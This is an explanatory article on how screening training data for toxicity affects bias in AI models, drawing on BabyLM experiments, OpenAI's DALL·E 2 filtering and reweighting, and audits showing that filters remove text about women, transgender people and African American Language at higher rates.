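A developer can search for a slur and delete every sentence that contains it. Stereotypes are harder to screen out because a model can learn them from ordinary text, such as thousands of sentences in which the nurse is a woman. The few controlled experiments suggest that some measures of bias fall when developers delete toxic text, and also when they even out how often different groups appear in the remaining text. But many filters delete more material about women and some minorities than about other people, which can make a model more biased.

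### Slurs and stereotypes

In these four invented sentences, X stands for a slur:

| Sentence | Contains a blocklisted word? | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Go home, you X." | Yes | How to insult someone |
| "The older boys called me an X every day." | Yes | How victims describe abuse |
| "Girls always give up on maths in the end." | No | A stereotype |
| "The nurse said she would be back at six." | No | Almost nothing by itself |

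A blocklist would delete the first two sentences but keep the other two, because words such as "girls" and "nurse" are too common to ban.

Real blocklists also contain some ordinary words and phrases. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked which entries matched most often in web sentences about named people. For a version of Hatebase, a list of hateful terms, the top five included "slave", "married to" and "of white", which are all common in history and biography.

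A classifier trained to recognise stereotypes could catch the sentence about girls and maths. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) calls this an explicit stereotype, because it appears in a single piece of text. Other kinds of bias are visible only across a whole dataset. Implicit stereotypes arise when a group keeps appearing with the same concept, and representation bias means some groups appear more often than others.

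Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences about nurses, 900 with "she" and 100 with "he". None contains anything a filter is designed to remove. If a filter deletes 5% of each kind by mistake, 855 with "she" and 95 with "he" remain, so 90% still use "she".

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find nearly 200 million people in a collection of captioned web images and label each person's apparent gender. They then counted how often men and women appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories of people. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on the collection.

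This supports the view that much of the bias lies in the balance of the data. But it is a correlation, so it does not show how much a model would change if a developer changed the counts. The remaining 30–40% could come from less direct associations or from the way the models learn.

### What a bias score measures

Most of the experiments on text use one or both of two tests. CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs like the one about lazy and diligent Italians. StereoSet offers the model three ways to continue a text: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. In both tests, the bias score is

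B = 100 × S / (S + A)

where S is the number of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more likely, and A is the number in which it finds the opposite more likely. A model that prefers the stereotype in 930 of 1,500 pairs scores 62, and one with no overall preference scores 50.

The score does not measure how strong each preference is. A model that assigns the stereotype a very slightly higher probability in every pair scores 100. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half of the pairs and slightly favours the opposite in the other half scores 50, although it could produce far more stereotypes.

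The tests also use sentences that the model didn't write. The model may assign both sentences such low probabilities that it would never write either, and the score doesn't measure bias in the many other sentences it might write instead. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* cites earlier research that found only a limited correlation between such scores and bias in practical tasks. In its own comparison of 25 models, even the two tests agreed only to a limited extent.

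In the same comparison, models with better language skills had higher bias scores. The correlation was 0.83 among nine small models and 0.75 among 16 standard ones. A model probably has to learn a language fairly well before it can pick up the stereotypes expressed in it. A filter could therefore lower the bias score by making the model worse at language, so an experiment has to measure both bias and language skill.

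### Removing toxic sentences

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tests directly whether toxic text makes a model more biased. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 100 million words, including transcripts of people talking to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Much of this text was meant for children, but two classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers checked 200 of these sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic.

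The experiment compared models trained on six altered versions of the training text with a model trained on the original. Bias was measured as the average of the two bias scores, and language ability as the average score on three tests of grammar and general knowledge.

| Change to the training text | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
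| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Smaller drop, if any | Slightly worse |
| Rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Add gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Worse at first, then close to the original |
| Add copies of random sentences | Slightly lower | Worse |
| Randomly change people's gender or race | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

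The matched removal weakened the model's language skills as much as deleting toxic sentences did, but it did not lower bias as much. Weaker language skills therefore do not explain the benefit of deleting toxic sentences.

It is less clear whether the benefit came from removing the insults or from changing how often each group appeared. Toxic sentences may mention women and minorities more often than other sentences do, so deleting them could also change the balance. A better control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

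Rewriting helped surprisingly little. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger language model, remove the toxicity from each sentence without changing its meaning, and they discarded the few it could not fix. They suggest that the rewritten text may have carried over the larger model's biases. The instruction to preserve meaning may also have limited the benefit, since a model that rewrites "those idiots can't drive" as "those people are poor drivers" removes the insult but keeps the stereotype.

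The paper plots the bias scores over the course of training but does not list the final values, so it is better evidence of which methods worked than of how much they helped. Chance may also explain part of the toxicity results, because the paper describes repeated runs with different seeds only for the gender-swapped copies.

### Changing the balance

In the same training text, words for men made up 2.07% of the total and words for women 1.03%. To even this out, the researchers added a copy of every sentence that had a gendered word, with the gender reversed, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. In the nurse example, this would add 900 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she", giving 1,000 of each.

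The gender-swapped copies made the training text 59% longer. The researchers compared the models after the same number of training steps, so the one with more text did not get more training. In all four seeds they tried, it stayed clearly less biased than the model trained on the original text, whose bias had kept growing. Adding the same number of random duplicates lowered bias only a little, so most of the effect did not come from repetition. Duplicating only the gendered sentences without swapping them would have been a closer control, because the random duplicates included sentences that mentioned nobody.

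The method that lowered bias most replaced text instead of adding to it. A language model went through the training text in short passages, picked a word that indicated someone's gender or race, and rewrote the passage with a randomly chosen alternative. It changed 84.9% of the passages. Almost all of the changes were to gender, and only 5.9% of the passages had a change of race, so the result is weak evidence about racial stereotypes. An earlier study had found a similar benefit when it trained RoBERTa, a standard language model, with about 800 times as much computation.

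That agreement is encouraging, but these small models are not generators in the usual sense. They resemble BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words, and the researchers say that such models cannot replace the large ones people use to write text. The small models are also not capable enough for more realistic tests of bias, and all the tests were in English. The researchers found that the small models responded to debiasing much as BERT did, but in that comparison they altered models that were already trained, not the original training text.

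Results from larger models are less encouraging. Görge and colleagues deleted explicit stereotypes from a dataset and balanced the groups by adding copies of texts with the group terms swapped, using gender, religion and age as test cases. The data became less biased by their measures, but models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not consistently do better on bias tests after being fine-tuned on it.

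This is weak evidence about screening before pretraining, but it suggests that cleaner data in the last stage of training may not be enough. Görge and colleagues also point out a flaw in many earlier studies, which compared a model fine-tuned on debiased text with the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a bias score by itself, so the comparison should be with a model fine-tuned on the original text.

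Swapping can also introduce errors. Changing "She" to "He" in "She gave birth in 1962" makes the sentence false, and a pope has no obvious equivalent in most other religions. Görge and colleagues tried to avoid such mistakes by having a language model check the grammar and context of each swap.

### How DALL·E 2's filters removed women

In 2022, OpenAI found that filtering violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data had made the image generator more biased. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company screened hundreds of millions of captioned images and corrected the added bias.

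To build the filters, the company first wrote a description of each kind of image it wanted to remove and collected a few hundred examples of what did and did not fit. It then trained a classifier on these examples. To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images they tended not to flag. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those too.

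OpenAI set the final threshold to catch as many rule-breaking images as possible, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that it could always teach the model more later, but that making it forget would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break the company's rules.

To test the filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, its earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered images and the other on all of them. The filtered version generally produced less graphic content when asked for it, although the company gives no rates. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew mostly men, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

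OpenAI suggested two reasons why its filter removed more images of women than of men. The original collection may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of them. The classifier may also have been more likely to flag pictures of women than comparable pictures of men. The company checked the effect by counting words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

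These overall figures do not fully explain the result for "a ceo". If the two words had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" would have fallen from 50% to

86 / (86 + 94) ≈ 47.8%

That is a small change compared with the near disappearance of female CEOs. The filter may have removed a larger share of the images of women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated an imbalance in its training data. The company does not say how many images it generated for the prompt, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

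### Giving the remaining images different weights

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining images count more during training. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image x was

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

where the two P's are the classifier's probabilities for each source. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 400 of the women and 100 of the men:

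| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pictures after filtering | 600 | 900 |
| Share after filtering | 40% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 | 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83 |
| Weighted number of pictures | 750 | 750 |

The developer calculates each picture's weight from the classifier's probabilities. Women appear in 50% of the unfiltered pictures and 40% of the filtered ones, so a picture of a woman has a probability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 5/9 of coming from the unfiltered set and 4/9 of coming from the filtered set. Its weight is the ratio of the two, 1.25. The developer multiplies the picture's training loss by this weight, which has about the same effect as showing it to the model 1.25 times as often.

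The second classifier must not be too good. A perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes and would treat all 1,500 survivors alike. Each survivor is one of 2,000 pictures in the first set and one of 1,500 in the second, so each would get the same weight:

(1/2,000) / (1/1,500) = 0.75

Women would then still make up 40% of the weighted total. OpenAI avoided this by using a very simple classifier, which could recognise broad categories of image but not the filter's exact rules.

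After the company fine-tuned the filtered version of GLIDE with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered version on the biased examples. The weighting also brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions to within 1% of their original levels. The caption count is the stronger evidence because the company gives no figures for the generated images.

Reweighting restored the original balance, which was already uneven. Even the unfiltered model drew more men than women as CEOs, and OpenAI did not try to fix that. Reweighting also cannot restore the variety of the deleted pictures. If a filter removes nearly every picture of women swimming, reweighting only makes the model train more often on the few that remain.

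A year later, OpenAI changed the filters themselves, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery. The card does not report how much these changes reduced the bias.

DALL·E 3 had a different imbalance, tending to draw people who looked white, young and female when a prompt did not specify who should appear. OpenAI dealt with this mainly by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people. The rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that were not supposed to have any. It can also change who appears in a picture without changing what the model has learned.

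### What text filters remove along with abuse

Text filters can also remove more material about some groups than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over web text and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. These are the results for six of the filters:

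| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
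| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Most of the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed text about women at a higher rate than text about men. Some of this is intentional, since among Western women the filters removed text about pornographic actors most often. The last two filters, which look for quality instead of toxicity, removed more text about men and were poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged.

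Filtering had little effect on the overall gender balance. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, based on the rates in the table. Most of the imbalance was already in the web text, although the figures cover only people with entries in Wikipedia-based databases, which list far more men.

Losses can be much larger for dialects. African American Language, a variety of English used by many African Americans, has its own grammar. For example, "He be driving" means he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search for it in 12 collections of training text. They found it in 0.18% of documents in the least filtered collection and 0.0009% of documents in a collection limited to educational pages.

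C4 allows a direct comparison, because it exists with and without its blocklist:

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The blocklist therefore removed documents classified as this dialect at nearly five times the average rate. However, when three native speakers read a sample of these documents, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents in any group. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the 37% may include a lot of spam.

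Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to the texts in African American Language, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. The number removed depends on the score threshold the developer sets. The two sets of texts also differed in length and probably in subject, so dialect may not fully explain the gap in scores. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics and social media posts, but such transcripts are rare online.

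The documents that survived filtering often represented the dialect poorly. Native speakers agreed that some texts in the filtered version of C4 contained features of the dialect, but they thought 51% of these were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The native speakers also judged about a quarter of the surviving texts to reinforce stereotypes, a lower rate than before filtering, so the blocklist did remove some harmful material. But they hardly agreed on which texts were stereotypical, and that figure is very uncertain.

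### The audit of filters and guardrails

Some groups may lose out both before and after training. Stranisci and colleagues compared four training-data filters with three guardrails, which are models that check prompts or outputs once a chatbot is in use. They examined about 73,000 web sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The table shows how often each tool flagged sentences about different groups, leaving out a fourth filter that flagged almost none of them:

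| Tool | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase blocklist | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The 76.8% applies only to sentences that some filter had already flagged, so it does not mean that the Shutterstock list would delete three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. The rates are useful for comparing what the tools target, but a developer would need rates for all sentences to know how much text about each group a filter would remove.

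The largest gaps were between regions. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans and 46.4% of those about Western Europeans. For Llama Guard, the figures were 95.9% and 6.5%. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the Central American sentences. These results suggest that many of the Central American sentences came from similar pages, perhaps sexual advertisements. If so, the gaps reflect how the web depicts Central Americans more than prejudice in the tools.

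The two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences in their sample, about the same share as for the filter-flagged sentences. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged as toxic explained how doctors examine a wart. The filters also missed text they were meant to catch. All four passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge marked as toxic or as harmful depictions of a group.

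These three studies show that filters change who appears in the training data, but not how much that changes a model's output, because none of them trained a generator on the filtered text. The DALL·E 2 case is stronger evidence about output because OpenAI compared two trained models.

### Repairing the damage

Developers who favour screening can reply that these are faults of particular filters. A classifier that considers context should keep many harmless sentences that a blocklist would remove. Perspective API removed mentions of the four groups in the first table at almost equal rates, but it removed only about one mention in a thousand, which left little room for the rates to differ. HarmFormer, a classifier that considers context, still raised many false alarms on hate and violence.

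Developers could also test their filters on text from different groups before using them. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found few attempts to limit the loss of text about minorities. They name Dolma as an exception because its makers checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

Reweighting could partly undo the loss of a dialect. In C4, the blocklist reduced the share of documents identified as African American Language from 0.113% to 0.077%, so giving the remaining ones a weight of about 1.5 would restore their original share. But it would give the same extra weight to the spam and the company accounts imitating the dialect. This is a more serious problem than in the DALL·E 2 case, where the remaining pictures did show women.

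Adding new text would avoid that problem if the text came from people who speak the dialect. Deas and colleagues recommend involving these speakers in choosing it, partly because collecting their conversations without consent could threaten their privacy. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did not write in the dialect. The aim would be a model that understands the dialect without writing in it. These studies did not test whether added text would achieve this.

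Screening has a good chance of reducing slurs and open insults, and Longpre and colleagues found that a strict filter halved toxic output. Screening had only a weak effect on hateful imagery, which suggests that even explicit content can be harder to reduce in pictures than in text. Deleting toxic text seems to help a little with stereotypes, but most of the evidence suggests that this bias lies in the balance of the remaining text. An ordinary filter does not try to improve that balance and may make it worse. A developer can check for this by counting mentions of each group before and after filtering, which took OpenAI a few minutes for DALL·E 2's hundreds of millions of captions.
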